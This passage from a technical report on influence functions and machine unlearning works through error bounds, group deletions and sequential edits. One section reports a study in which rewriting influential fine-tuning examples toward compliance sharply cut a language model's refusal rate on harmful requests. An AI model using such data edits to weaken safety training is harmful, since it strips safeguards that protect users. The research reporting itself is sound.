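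A shortfall that depends only on p does not distort comparisons between groups of the same size. But the shortfall can be much larger for a group of similar examples. For example, if we fit a line through the origin to six points, three identical ones at x = 3 and three others at x = 1, each copy at x = 3 has a leverage of 9/30 = 0.3. Deleting one copy changes the slope only a little, because two identical points remain, but deleting all three changes it 21 times as much. The influence estimate for all three is only three times the estimate for one, and it recovers a tenth of the true change. In general, deleting c copies with leverage h has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of deleting one, and this ratio grows without limit as ch approaches 1.

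Deletions can also work against each other. Deleting example i changes the residual of example j from rⱼ to

rⱼ + hᵢⱼ rᵢ / (1 − hᵢᵢ)

where hᵢᵢ is the leverage of i and hᵢⱼ the cross-leverage. If rⱼ = 1, rᵢ = 3, hᵢᵢ = 0.4 and hᵢⱼ = −0.3, the residual of j falls from 1 to −0.5. Deleting j alone would have raised the prediction for j, but after the deletion of i, deleting j lowers it.

*Most Influential Subset Selection* proves that, because of these interactions, picking the examples with the largest leave-one-out effects can miss the group with the largest joint effect, even when those effects are exact. For the same reason, the paper questions measures that assume additivity, such as the linear datamodeling score.

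### The squared-distance bound

When the loss is not quadratic, the Newton step has an error too, because the curvature changes on the way to the new minimum. For a strongly convex loss, a short derivation gives an upper bound on this error.

Let F be the average loss on the retained data, θ̂ the current parameters and d the movement from θ̂ to the minimum of F. The limit depends on two numbers, M and μ. M bounds how fast F's Hessian changes, so the Hessians at two points a distance s apart differ by at most Ms. The least curvature, μ, is a positive lower bound on the eigenvalues of F's Hessian.

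The gradient of F is zero at the new minimum. Its value at θ̂ is therefore −H̄d, where H̄ is the average Hessian along the straight line between the two points. The Newton step uses Hᵣ, the Hessian at θ̂, and comes to Hᵣ⁻¹H̄d. Its error is

Newton step − d = Hᵣ⁻¹ (H̄ − Hᵣ) d

A point a fraction t of the way along the line is t‖d‖ from θ̂, so the Hessian there differs from Hᵣ by at most Mt‖d‖. Averaged over the line, the difference is at most M‖d‖/2. The inverse Hessian lengthens a vector by a factor of at most 1/μ, so

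error of the Newton step ≤ (M / 2μ) ‖d‖²

The distance ‖d‖ in turn depends on how much data the edit removes. At θ̂ the gradients of all the examples cancel, so the gradient of F comes entirely from the absence of the deleted ones. If no example's gradient is longer than G, deleting a fraction p leaves a gradient of length at most pG/(1 − p). The slope rises by at least μ per unit of distance, and therefore

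‖d‖ ≤ pG / ((1 − p)μ)

For small edits, the bound on the distance grows in proportion to p, and the bound on the error grows in proportion to p². Substituting the distance bound into the error bound puts μ³ in the denominator, which explains the 1/λ³ in the older bounds. Koh and colleagues proved a bound of this type for deleting groups, which also grows with the square of the group's size.

The influence step has a further error because it ignores the curvature lost when data is deleted. For the average of ten numbers, M is zero and the Newton step is exact, but the influence step is off by p²/(1 − p) times the average residual of the deleted numbers. This error is also quadratic for small p, so its share of the true change grows in proportion to p.

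The bound is uninformative when the loss is nearly flat in some directions. Leaving the parameters unchanged gives an error of ‖d‖, and the bound exceeds this when ‖d‖ is greater than 2μ/M. With M = 1 and μ = 0.0001, that happens at a distance of 0.0002. If the new minimum is 0.01 away, the bound is 0.5, so it does not guarantee that the Newton step is better than leaving the parameters unchanged. In a trained network the lowest Hessian eigenvalue is typically zero or negative, and the bound then does not apply because it requires a positive μ. Damping makes μ positive, but the step then approximates the minimum of a different objective.

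A worst-case bound may be far above the actual error, but the two can be equal in a flat direction. In the earlier example of a direction with curvature 0.0001 that grows by 0.0001 per unit, the Newton step was 100 units and the minimum was 13.2 units away. The error was therefore 100 − 13.2, or about 87, and the bound is also about 87 (0.5 × 13.2²).

For random groups, though, the limit on the distance is too high, because it assumes that all the deleted gradients point the same way. Random gradients partly cancel, so the length of their sum grows roughly as √k, and the squared length as k. Rubinstein and Hopkins worked out the resulting rates for logistic regression with n examples and d normally distributed features, where k and d are both much smaller than √n. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

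| Deleted group | Error of the Newton step | Gap between the Newton and influence steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average over random groups | kd / n² | (k + d)√(kd) / n² |
| Worst group | (k² + kd) / n² | (k² + d√(kd)) / n² |

For random groups, the gap is √(k/d) + √(d/k) times the Newton error, which is about ten times that error when there are 100 features per deleted example. This explains why the Newton step is much more accurate in models with many parameters. For the worst groups, the Newton step's advantage disappears when k is much larger than d, because k² then dominates both columns. Rubinstein and Hopkins chose this setting for its simplicity. They expect similar rates for other convex losses and perhaps for non-convex models, but they haven't proved either.

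### A minimum that disappears

Strong convexity also guarantees that the edited loss has a minimum for the step to approach. Without it, an edit can remove the minimum altogether. Take a model with one parameter and the training loss

θ⁴/4 − θ²/2

which has minima at 1 and −1. Suppose that training ended at 1, where the curvature 3θ² − 1 equals 2. Now remove weight ε from an example whose loss is −θ. The objective becomes

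θ⁴/4 − θ²/2 + εθ

and its gradient is zero where θ³ − θ + ε = 0. The example's gradient is −1, so the influence estimate is 1 − ε/2. The example has no curvature of its own, so the Newton step gives the same answer. The next term in the Taylor expansion is −3ε²/8.

| ε | Influence estimate | With the second-order term | Minimum reached from θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.946 | 0.946 |
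| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.816 | 0.786 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.740 | −1.16 |

The squared-distance bound still holds at ε = 0.3, because its derivation needs only the curvature at the starting point if the new minimum is known to exist. With M = 6 and μ = 2, the bound allows an error of up to 0.068, and the actual error is 0.064.

The positive minimum disappears between ε = 0.3 and ε = 0.4. For positive θ, the expression θ − θ³ has a maximum of 0.385 at θ = 0.577. As ε approaches 0.385, the minimum moves down to θ = 0.577 and merges with the local maximum that separates the two minima. Above 0.385, the only remaining minimum is at a negative θ, near −1.16 when ε = 0.4. The influence estimate of 0.80 is then off by 1.96.

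Higher-order corrections cannot predict this jump. The Taylor series describes the path of the minimum that starts at 1, and that path ends at ε = 0.385, where the curvature falls to zero and the path becomes infinitely steep. For larger ε the series diverges. The minimum at −1.16 belongs to a separate path, which starts at −1 when ε = 0. Splitting a large edit into small steps and recomputing the curvature each time would track the first path more closely, but only up to ε = 0.385.

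The gradient at the estimated parameters gives little warning. At ε = 0.3, the gradient residual is 0.064 and the minimum is 0.064 away. At ε = 0.4, the residual is only 0.112. A short warm start could also mislead, because the slope near θ = 0.58 is about 0.015, so gradient descent moves very slowly there before continuing to the other valley.

### Large errors with high correlations

Bae and colleagues found that linearization error in neural networks rises as more data is removed, but the most extensive tests on groups use convex models. Koh and colleagues trained logistic regressions on five datasets, including hospital records, emails and handwritten digits. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. To try to make the approximation fail, they formed most of the groups from examples that shared a feature, clustered together,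 belonged to one class or strongly influenced the same test example.

The errors were often large, both in absolute terms and relative to the true effect. Yet the Spearman correlations between estimated and actual effects were between 0.89 and 0.99. The estimates were usually too small, except for groups whose removal lowered the loss on a test example. When the test loss curves upwards, the curvature adds a positive amount to every change, which the influence estimate leaves out. Rises in the loss are therefore larger than estimated, and falls are smaller.

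Koh and colleagues also tested groups that arose naturally. In a dataset of sentences about chemicals and diseases, each group held the examples one automatic rule had labelled, and the correlation was 1. In a dataset of sentence pairs, each group held the examples one of 380 crowdworkers had written, and the correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.86 across genres of text. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict that worker's influence.

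The rankings stay accurate despite large errors if the estimate for every group is too small by a similar factor. Rubinstein and Hopkins attribute the pattern to this similarity, because when most examples have similar leverage h, dividing each influence by 1 − h changes the scale but hardly affects the order. For a classifier of cats and dogs, however, they found that the shortfall varied greatly with how the groups were chosen, and the influence estimates no longer ranked the groups correctly.

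Koh and colleagues constructed two cases where the correlation breaks down. In one, they drew 120 points with 60 features from two overlapping classes and looked for pairs of points whose influence and Newton steps differed most in direction. They then built a test example for which the influence and Newton estimates were almost unrelated and sometimes had opposite signs. Deleting two points was enough because, with only two examples per feature, each point supplies much of the curvature in some direction. In the other case, they deleted copies of single points. The estimates then have the right sign, but how far they fall short depends on how much other data lies in the same direction, so a group with a small estimated effect can have a large real one.

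*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) gives a more general argument for adding up influences. When the training set is a random selection of examples, the average effect of deleting a group equals the sum of the separate influences plus a residual term. But this average is over many possible training sets. Someone who deletes all of one hospital's records from one dataset is removing a single coherent group, and interactions between examples matter most in such groups.

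### Corrections for groups

Two methods are meant to recover part of what the influence step omits, and neither requires a new inverse Hessian for each group. One adds a second-order term, and the other rescales each example's influence.

Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, start from the observation that deleting a fraction p of the data gives more weight to every example that remains. Accounting for this divides the influence step by 1 − p. Call the result s. The second-order estimate of the change is then

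s + [p / (1 − p)] (H⁻¹H_S − I) s

where H is the Hessian of the average loss on all the data and H_S that of the average loss on the deleted group. The added term is zero if the group has the same curvature as the rest of the data, and lengthens the step in directions where the group has more.

The rescaled influence function of Rubinstein and Hopkins computes a separate Newton step for deleting each example and adds the steps. In linear regression, this replaces (I − V)⁻¹ with a diagonal matrix whose entries are 1/(1 − h), which fully accounts for each example's own leverage but ignores cross-leverage.

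The difference shows up in three small regressions from this report: the average of ten numbers, the line with a far point at x = 4, and the line with three copies at x = 3. The table gives the share of the true change that each method recovers.

| Deletion | Influence step | Second-order estimate | Rescaled influence | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of the ten numbers | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
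| The far point | 0.20 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All three copies | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

The second-order estimate works best for a large group of ordinary examples, and rescaling works best for a few examples with high leverage. Both are far off for the copies, where most of the effect comes from interactions within the group.

Tests on real data show the same pattern. Basu and colleagues compared first-order and second-order estimates for logistic regression, deleting up to 60% of the training examples. On handwritten digits, adding the second-order term raised the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining by more than 40% for almost every group with over 36% of the data. It made little difference for small random groups. The second-order estimates took modestly longer to compute, averaging 28 seconds per group compared with 17 for the first-order estimates.

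Rubinstein and Hopkins also used logistic regression, deleting between 0.1% and 5% of the examples from five datasets of images, sounds and emails. The rescaled estimates were close to the retraining results in nearly every case, whereas the plain influence estimates were typically too small. Rescaling helped most when there were few examples per parameter and a weak penalty on large parameters. An informal analysis of least squares suggests that the rescaled estimate stays close to the Newton step while the number of deleted examples is well below n/√d, which is 200 for n = 10,000 examples and d = 2,500 parameters.

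Neither correction accounts for the change in curvature as the parameters move. Basu and colleagues drop the third derivative of the loss because they assume it is small, and the Newton step doesn't include it. In the example with the vanishing minimum, the second-order term −3ε²/8 comes entirely from that derivative, so neither method would produce it.

This may be one reason the second-order estimate improved so little on the first-order one for a neural network. Basu and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on handwritten digits and deleted between 10% and 50% of the training data. Both estimates were too small, and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining, although the second-order estimate did slightly better. The Hessian was not positive definite and needed damping, so the size of the edit was not the only source of error. Rubinstein and Hopkins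 tested rescaling only on logistic regression.

### Deleting and rewriting examples in language models

An edit's size depends on more than the number of examples, because rewriting an example's content can change a model more than removing the example. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared rewriting with removal on the same examples in four open-weight language models with one to seven billion parameters.

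Luo and colleagues studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC influence scores to rank the fine-tuning examples by their estimated effect on the probability of abstaining responses to 300 separate questions. From this ranking, they selected the top 2.5% of the data, supposedly helpful for abstention, and the bottom 2.5%, supposedly harmful. They then deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and replaced the responses. Each time, they fine-tuned again from the same base model with the data in the same order.

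Deletion and doubling had weak, inconsistent effects, some in the opposite direction to the prediction. Other weights did not produce the steady relationship between weight and abstention that a linear response would. Rewriting had much larger effects in both directions. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after Luo and colleagues replaced the selected responses with abstentions.

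| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting influential examples always raised abstention 2 to 16 percentage points more than rewriting random ones. The examples with high influence scores were therefore relevant to abstention, even though the scores did not predict the effect of deleting them. Many of the selected examples involved unanswerable questions, and some of the original responses gave answers anyway, which left more room for change.

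The two edits probably differ so much because of their gradients. Deleting a response the model already predicts well removes very little gradient, and other examples may teach the same behaviour. A rewritten response that the model predicts poorly has a large gradient and moves the model in a new direction.

Luo and colleagues checked part of this explanation by recomputing the scores with the new responses at the end of the original fine-tuning run. The scores rose sharply, and those of the supposedly harmful examples changed sign. For abstaining responses, then, the formula gave the right direction when it used the new gradient. They did not test whether it also predicted the size of the effect, which would be necessary for using the formula to make edits. The linear estimate for a rewritten example grows with the gradient of the new response, so the edits with the largest predicted effects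 are also the most likely to fall outside the region where the estimate holds.

The results were similar for safety training in OLMo2-7B. On HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, the original model scored 0.841. Deleting the supposedly helpful examples lowered the score to 0.825, and deleting random examples lowered it more, to 0.806. Rewriting the supposedly helpful examples to encourage compliance lowered it to 0.416, while rewriting random examples the same way lowered it to 0.631. Rewriting the supposedly helpful examples to encourage refusal raised the score only from 0.841 to 0.859, and the score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals of harmless requests, fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

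Luo and colleagues retrained from the base model and approximated the curvature, so differences in the starting point and errors in the Hessian may have contributed to the weak effects of deletion, in addition to linearization error.

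## How error accumulates over repeated edits

Deletion requests rarely arrive all at once. A company that answers them one by one makes sequential edits, each starting from the parameters the last one produced. Those parameters are usually slightly away from the minimum, so from the second edit onwards the influence formula's first premise, that the parameters start at a minimum, is false. Whether the errors then accumulate or shrink depends largely on which gradient the update uses.

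### Two updates that agree only at a minimum

The algebra is simplest with the sum of the examples' losses instead of their average, since both have the same minimum. Let θ be the current parameters and g_z the gradient of the loss on z, the next example to delete. Let gᵣ and Hᵣ be the gradient and Hessian of the summed loss on the data that will remain. There are two ways to write the Newton step:

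deleted-gradient update: θ + Hᵣ⁻¹ g_z

retained-gradient update: θ − Hᵣ⁻¹ gᵣ

Before the deletion, the summed loss has some gradient u at θ. Removing z subtracts its gradient, so gᵣ = u − g_z, and the two updates differ by Hᵣ⁻¹u. At an exact minimum, u is zero and the updates are identical, so the difference does not matter for a single edit. After an imperfect edit, u is the residual gradient left by that edit. The retained-gradient update includes a correction for this residual, but it needs a pass through all the remaining data. The deleted-gradient update omits the correction and needs the gradient of only one example.

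The average of the numbers 1 to 10 shows the difference between the two updates. If earlier edits have left the parameter at 5.6 instead of 5.5, the summed loss has a gradient of 10 × 5.6 − 55 = 1. Deleting the number 10 should then bring the parameter to 5. The deleted-gradient update gives 5.6 − 4.4/9 = 5.11, while the retained-gradient update gives 5.6 − 5.4/9 = 5, which is exact.

The deleted-gradient update increases the error from 0.10 to 0.11, although the Newton step adds no error of its own on a quadratic loss. The residual is still exactly 1, but the curvature now comes from only nine examples, so the same residual means a larger error. After the numbers 6 to 10 are all deleted, the error is 1/5 = 0.2, and with only one number left it would be 1.

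### Why the bounds add up

Chien, Pan and Milenkovic (2022), in *Certified Graph Unlearning*, prove a general limit for the deleted-gradient update. Their data are graphs, such as networks of papers that cite one another. Their model mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours before fitting a linear classifier. The loss is convex and includes a penalty on large parameters.

Suppose one edit from an exact minimum leaves a gradient residual with norm at most r. After T edits, the residual is some vector u. Chien and colleagues subtract the linear term uᵀθ from the loss, which makes the current parameters an exact minimum of the modified loss. The linear term has no curvature, so subtracting it leaves the Hessian unchanged. It is also the same before and after the next deletion, so it cancels out of the gradient difference used in the update. The next edit therefore takes the same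 step on both losses and leaves a residual of norm at most r on the modified one. Restoring the linear term adds u to that residual, so each edit increases the norm by at most r. By induction, the norm after T edits is at most T times r.

Inherited error persists for the same reason. The update would be identical if u were zero, so it cannot correct that error.

The actual residual may grow more slowly than T times r, because the errors of separate edits can point in different directions and partly cancel. For least squares, the Hessian is the same at all parameter settings, so r is zero and the residual does not grow.

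Some edits add more error than others. Chien and colleagues' bound on r for deleting a node grows roughly with the square of the node's number of connections, because its features have spread to all its neighbours. They removed training nodes one at a time and confirmed that well-connected nodes leave larger residuals. A few such deletions could therefore account for much of the total error.

The worst-case value of r can be too large to be useful. For the deletion of one link from Cora, a graph with 1,208 training nodes, Chien and colleagues' formula gives a bound of about 90,000 with their usual penalty and other settings. Yet setting every parameter to zero would leave a residual of at most 1,208, because no example's loss gradient is longer than 1. They therefore also compute a tighter bound from the data at each edit. These bounds add up in the same way, and their running total can be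 checked against a removal budget.

### Splitting one edit into several

Dividing a large edit into smaller ones can help, because the error of a single edit grows faster than the edit's size. In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021) use the influence formula to rewrite examples as well as delete them, for instance to erase a leaked phone number from many emails. For convex losses, they prove that the gradient residual after changing features is at most proportional to the square of the number of changed examples. Splitting such an edit into ten equal parts gives each part a hundredth of the original bound, so the ten bounds add up to a tenth of the original.

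This gain depends on recomputing the gradients and the Hessian between the parts. If they all come from the original parameters, the influence estimates add, and splitting the edit changes nothing. The table shows the effect of recomputing them when the numbers 6 to 10 are deleted from the average of 1 to 10, starting with the largest. The correct final average is 3. All rows use influence steps, whose Hessian still includes the examples being deleted.

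| Method | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One step for all five numbers | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| Five steps, deleted number's current gradient, original Hessian | 3.86 | 0.86 |
| Five steps, deleted number's current gradient, current Hessian | 3.42 | 0.42 |
| Five steps, retained-data gradient, current Hessian | 3.10 | 0.10 |

In the last row, each step covers between five sixths and nine tenths of the distance to the new average, whether that distance comes from the latest deletion or from earlier errors. Earlier errors therefore shrink quickly, and most of the remaining error comes from the latest edit.

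Reusing one inverse Hessian across repeated updates saves time, but Warnecke and colleagues note that it makes the approximation less accurate. For a classifier of Android malware with about 2,000 features, they found that inverting the Hessian took roughly 90% of the run time of an update. Ten updates that share an inverse would take about twice as long as one, while ten updates with a new inverse each time would take ten times as long. One update took 0.63 seconds and retraining took 6.82 seconds, so ten updates with new inverses would take nearly as long as retraining.

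They also split edits in a neural network, because making them all in one update would have needed too much memory. They swapped some of the labels in CIFAR-10, trained a convolutional network with 1.8 million parameters on the corrupted data, and then used the influence formula to correct the labels in batches of 512, changing only the last, fully connected layers. With 2,500 wrong labels (five batches), the corrected network came close to the accuracy of one trained on clean data. The results worsened steadily as the number of wrong labels rose, and with 10,000 (about 20 batches), the correction was insufficient.

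This decline is weak evidence that errors accumulate. Accuracy also fell with the number of wrong labels when Warnecke and colleagues continued training on the corrected data, a method that uses no influence formula. The updates also did not change the convolutional layers, so whatever those layers had learned from the wrong labels stayed in the network, however accurate each update was.

### When a self-correcting update settles

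The retained-gradient update can correct old errors, but only if it starts close enough to the new minimum. The squared-distance bound for a single Newton step shows how close. Let e be the distance between the current parameters and the minimum they were meant to reach, and let d be an upper limit on how far one deletion moves that minimum. The next edit then starts at most e + d from its target. With M again limiting how fast the Hessian changes, μ the least curvature, and a = M/(2μ), the error after the edit satisfies

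e_next ≤ a(e + d)²

If the bound settles, it does so at a level where both sides are equal:

ae² + (2ad − 1)e + ad² = 0

The smaller solution is

e = [1 − 2ad − √(1 − 4ad)] / (2a)

The square root is real only if 4ad is at most 1. In that case, a sequence that starts with no error approaches this level as edits accumulate and never exceeds it. If 4ad is greater than 1, no such level exists and the bound grows without limit.

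The table shows the bound for a = 1. The last column gives the additive bound for the deleted-gradient update, where d also limits the length of each step. Each step of this update leaves a new residual of at most Md²/2, which corresponds to a distance of at most ad², and these amounts add up across steps.

| Edits | Retained-gradient, d = 0.1 | Retained-gradient, d = 0.2 | Retained-gradient, d = 0.3 | Deleted-gradient, d = 0.3 |
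|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.058 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.073 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.076 | 1.08 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.013 | 0.076 | 4.81 | 1.08 |
| 14 | 0.013 | 0.076 | 698 | 1.26 |

At d = 0.1, the bound settles near 0.013, slightly above the error of a single edit, whereas the additive bound would reach 0.1 after ten edits and 1 after a hundred. At d = 0.2, the bound settles near 0.076, almost twice the error of a single edit.

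At d = 0.3, the bound rises by only about 0.05 per edit for the first few edits, then grows rapidly. The additive bound grows steadily and is lower from the tenth edit on. The bounds differ because a Newton step that starts far from the optimum can overshoot, and a retained-gradient update takes longer steps as the inherited error grows. The deleted-gradient update does not correct inherited error, so it cannot overshoot in this way.

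These are upper limits, so a growing bound does not prove that the actual error grows. But the condition for the bound to settle, that d is at most μ/(2M), is hard to meet when the loss is nearly flat in some directions. Suppose that the average loss has M = 1 and μ = 0.0001, and that no example's gradient is longer than 1. Then d can be at most 0.00005. Deleting one of n examples can move the minimum by about 1/(nμ), so the condition is guaranteed to hold only with about 200 million training examples or more. If the least curvature is zero or negative, no amount of data is enough.

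One remedy is to take a second Newton step after each deletion, starting from where the first one landed. The bound becomes

e_next ≤ a³(e + d)⁴

With a = 1 and d = 0.3, the error settles near 0.009 instead of growing without bound. The second step roughly doubles the computation per edit, because it requires computing another gradient and solving another linear system with the Hessian at the new parameters.

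### How many Newton steps each deletion needs

*Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (Shang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) works out how many Newton steps are enough for long sequences of deletions. The analysis assumes that the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of training examples, that the inputs follow a normal distribution, and that the loss is convex and includes a penalty that keeps its curvature above a positive constant. Ridge regression and logistic regression with such a penalty both qualify. The deletions may remove any fixed fraction of the data short of all of it.

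To certify removal, they add random noise to each model before publishing it. If the edited parameters lie within a distance τ of the retrained ones, noise in proportion to τ makes the two published models almost indistinguishable. Enough noise would certify any method but ruin the predictions, so they need enough Newton steps to make τ small enough that the noise does little harm.

How many steps this takes depends on what the developer may keep and on whether the guarantee must cover each published model separately or all of them together. If the developer may store the parameters from before the noise was added, the next edit can start from them. But those unpublished parameters may still carry traces of deleted data, so a stricter rule allows the developer to keep only the published model. A guarantee for each model separately does not protect against someone who collects all the published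 models and combines the evidence. Covering the whole sequence of T models requires noise √T times as large for the same τ.

The table gives the results of Shang and colleagues without constants, and mostly without logarithmic factors.

| Next edit starts from | Guarantee covers | Distance τ before noise | Newton steps | Noise per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden parameters | Each model | 1/√n | 1 | 1/√n |
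| Hidden parameters | Whole sequence | 1/n | 2 | √T/n |
| Published model | Each model | 1/n | 2 | 1/n |
| Published model | Whole sequence | 1/n | 3 | √T/n |

In all four cases, the rise in expected loss on new data, compared with exact retraining, shrinks towards zero as n grows.

The simple recursion could not have produced these results. With the summed loss and fixed penalty that Shang and colleagues use, their limit on the distance that one deletion moves the minimum does not shrink as n grows, so 4ad may exceed 1 for a dataset of any size. They prove a finer bound, in which c, α and β are numbers and e is again the inherited error:

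e_next ≤ c + αe + βe²

Expanding a(e + d)² gives the same three kinds of term, with ad² in place of c and 2ad in place of α. In the finer bound, however, c and α shrink roughly as 1/√n, because a deletion changes many parameters and predictions, each only slightly. In these models, the change in the Hessian depends on the largest of these small changes, not on the total distance.

If the error e inherited from earlier deletions is about 1/√n, then αe and βe² are both about 1/n. Nearly all the error after the next step is therefore the fresh error c, which is about 1/√n however many deletions came before. A second Newton step roughly squares the error, reducing it to about 1/n.

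Starting the next edit from the published model feeds the noise back into that edit. In the simple recursion, noise of length s increases the starting distance from e + d to e + d + s. With a = 1 and d = 0.1, noise of length 0.1 makes the bound settle at 0.076 instead of 0.013, and noise of length 0.2 makes the bound grow without limit. Because of this feedback, the rules that allow only the published model require one more step than the corresponding rules with hidden parameters.

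Shang and colleagues also show that the numbers of steps cannot be lower with their choice of tolerances and noise. In each case that needs two or three steps, some models will almost certainly need that many for at least one deletion in a long sequence. Other deletions in the same sequence may need fewer, and setting the noise differently could change the numbers.

After each step, the algorithm checks the gradient of the retained-data loss. If its length is at most μτ, strong convexity guarantees that the minimum lies within τ, and the edit is finished. If the gradient is still too large after the allowed number of steps, the algorithm switches to ordinary gradient descent until it meets this limit. The Newton steps use the conjugate gradient method instead of an exact inverse. Each solution is accurate enough to add at most τ/8 to the error, so solver error does not build up over the sequence.

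### Three hundred deletions in a convex model

Shang and colleagues tested the stricter rule, under which each edit starts from the published model, on penalized logistic regressions. In one experiment, they trained a model with 300 parameters on 1,200 examples and deleted 300 of them one at a time, repeating this 20 times for each type of guarantee. They measured the distance from the exactly retrained model in units of the tolerance, 1/1,200.

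With noise for the whole sequence, the last edit started at an average distance of 3,347 units, or about 2.8 in the parameters' own scale. The noise formula gives a length of about 2.6, so most of this distance came from the noise rather than the deletion. The first Newton step reduced the distance to 139 units, and the accepted parameters were on average 0.028 units away. With noise for separate models, the final distance was 0.022 units.

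The algorithm continues until the gradient check succeeds, so these small final errors do not show that every edit corrects itself naturally. Shang and colleagues make the same point. The sharp drop after the first step is more informative because it happened before the check could trigger further steps.

A separate experiment used data that vary far more in some directions than in others, which makes the Hessian harder to work with. In ten sequences of 300 deletions with noise for the whole sequence, 14 of the 3,000 deletions failed the check after the third Newton step and needed the fallback. These failures are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees success within three steps only for large enough n and typical datasets, but they show that the check is necessary at practical sizes. Two versions of gradient descent needed 125 and 132 times as many arithmetic operations as the Newton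 method, even with the fallback included in the Newton total.

A third experiment varied n from 600 to 4,800 and recorded the largest rise in expected loss at any point in the sequence. This maximum fell roughly as n^−1.4 with noise for each model and n^−0.9 with noise for the whole sequence. The theory predicts exponents of −1.5 and −1 when the number of deletions is proportional to n. The match is encouraging, but four values of n are too few to establish the rates.

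The guarantees apply only if the order of deletions is fixed in advance and does not depend on the data, so they do not cover people who ask for deletion because of what a published model revealed about them. Shang and colleagues list both this case and non-convex models as open problems.

The gradient check would also fail without convexity. In the earlier example where an edit makes a minimum disappear, the gradient residual is small even though the minimum that training would reach is far away. A developer relying on this check would accept the edit and start the next one from the wrong parameters.

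### Repeated edits to deep networks

Bui and colleagues tested sequential deletion in deep networks with the stochastic version of their cubic-regularized method. This version computes gradients on batches of retained data, so it can correct earlier errors as the retained-gradient update does.

For the last round of deletions, each cell in the table gives the accuracy of the retrained network and then that of the edited one, in percent. ResNet-18, which has 11 million parameters, classifies images from CIFAR-10. Llama-2 sorts news articles into four topics.

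| Network and deleted data | Rounds | Deleted data | Retained data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, one class | 5 | 0.0 / 2.3 | 91.2 / 90.3 | 77.5 / 77.6 |
| ResNet-18, two classes (one run) | 10 | 0.0 / 0.4 | 99.4 / 97.0 | 81.6 / 81.0 |
| Llama-2, one topic | 3 | 0.0 / 4.0 | 95.2 / 90.0 | 70.6 / 67.9 |
| Llama-2, random articles | 6 | 94.6 / 91.5 | 95.4 / 91.6 | 94.5 / 90.4 |

For ResNet-18, the edited network stayed close to the retrained one over five and even ten rounds. The last row is a cleaner test for unwanted drift, because deleting a random tenth of the articles should change very little. The original model had a test accuracy of 94.6%, and retraining barely changed it. But the edits lowered accuracy by about four percentage points, with considerable variation between the three runs. A similar test on ResNet-18 showed no such loss.

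How long the original network had trained also mattered. When Bui and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for 50 epochs instead of 10 and again deleted a class in several rounds, the edited network reached 87.3% accuracy on the retained data and 74.5% on the test data, compared with 99.9% and 84.5% for retraining. Longer training flattened more directions of the loss in their smaller network, which may explain part of the gap, but they did not measure the Hessian of ResNet-18.

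By contrast, DELETE, the heuristic method that almost matched retraining after a single deletion from the small FashionMNIST network, did worse on the ResNet-18 trained for less time. After five rounds, its accuracy on retained data fell to 77.2% on the network trained for 10 epochs but stayed at 98.0% on the one trained for 50. A ranking of methods based on one deletion or one training length may therefore not hold for a sequence of deletions.

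Five or ten rounds are also too few to show whether an error has settled. In the recursion with d = 0.3, the bound looks almost linear for the first five edits and grows rapidly only after the tenth. In their longest sequence, Bui and colleagues gradually removed one class from the FashionMNIST network over 60 rounds. With reasonable settings, accuracy on the retained data ended between 86.6% and 91.0%, compared with 92.5% for retraining. When they removed a whole class at once, the same method came within 0.3 points of retraining. The larger gap after 60 rounds suggests that some error accumulated, but the experiments used different random seeds and did not always delete the same class.

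The results on generated text were less favourable. Bui and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on 4,000 invented questions and answers, then deleted 80 pairs in each of five rounds. They scored the model's answers with ROUGE, which measures how much of the wording matches the correct answer. On the deleted questions, the score fell from 0.625 to 0.455, but retraining gave 0.390, so the edits removed too little of what the model had learned from the deleted data. On the retained questions, the score fell from 0.587 to 0.484, while retraining barely lowered it, so the edits also removed too much of what the model had learned from the remaining data.

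Text scores can also miss remaining traces of deleted data. In a variant of this experiment, Bui and colleagues used an attack to try to tell the deleted pairs from similar pairs that the model had never trained on. On a measure where random guessing would score 50, the attack scored 99.0 on the original model, 97.5 after five rounds of edits and 63.7 on a model retrained without the deleted pairs. By this measure, the edited model was still much closer to the original than to the retrained model.

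Those experiments trained only a small set of added parameters. When Bui and colleagues fine-tuned all of Llama-2's parameters and repeated the five rounds once, the unedited model scored closer to a retrained model than the output of any method they tried. The score combines performance on deleted, retained and test data.

Bui and colleagues conclude that their method accumulates little error, but their experiments do not isolate accumulation. They do not report the gradient residual after each round, and for the larger networks they do not report the result of deleting the same data in a single edit. A shortfall after five rounds could therefore come from five small errors that added up or from one large error in the last round.

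The good results may not come from the Hessian either, because a method that computes gradients on the retained data also continues the original training. Bui and colleagues mislabelled a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images and then deleted mislabelled images over ten rounds. Test accuracy rose from 82.0% to 85.9% with the cubic method and to 86.4% with ordinary gradient descent on the retained data, while retraining reached 89.8%.

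## When full retraining becomes necessary

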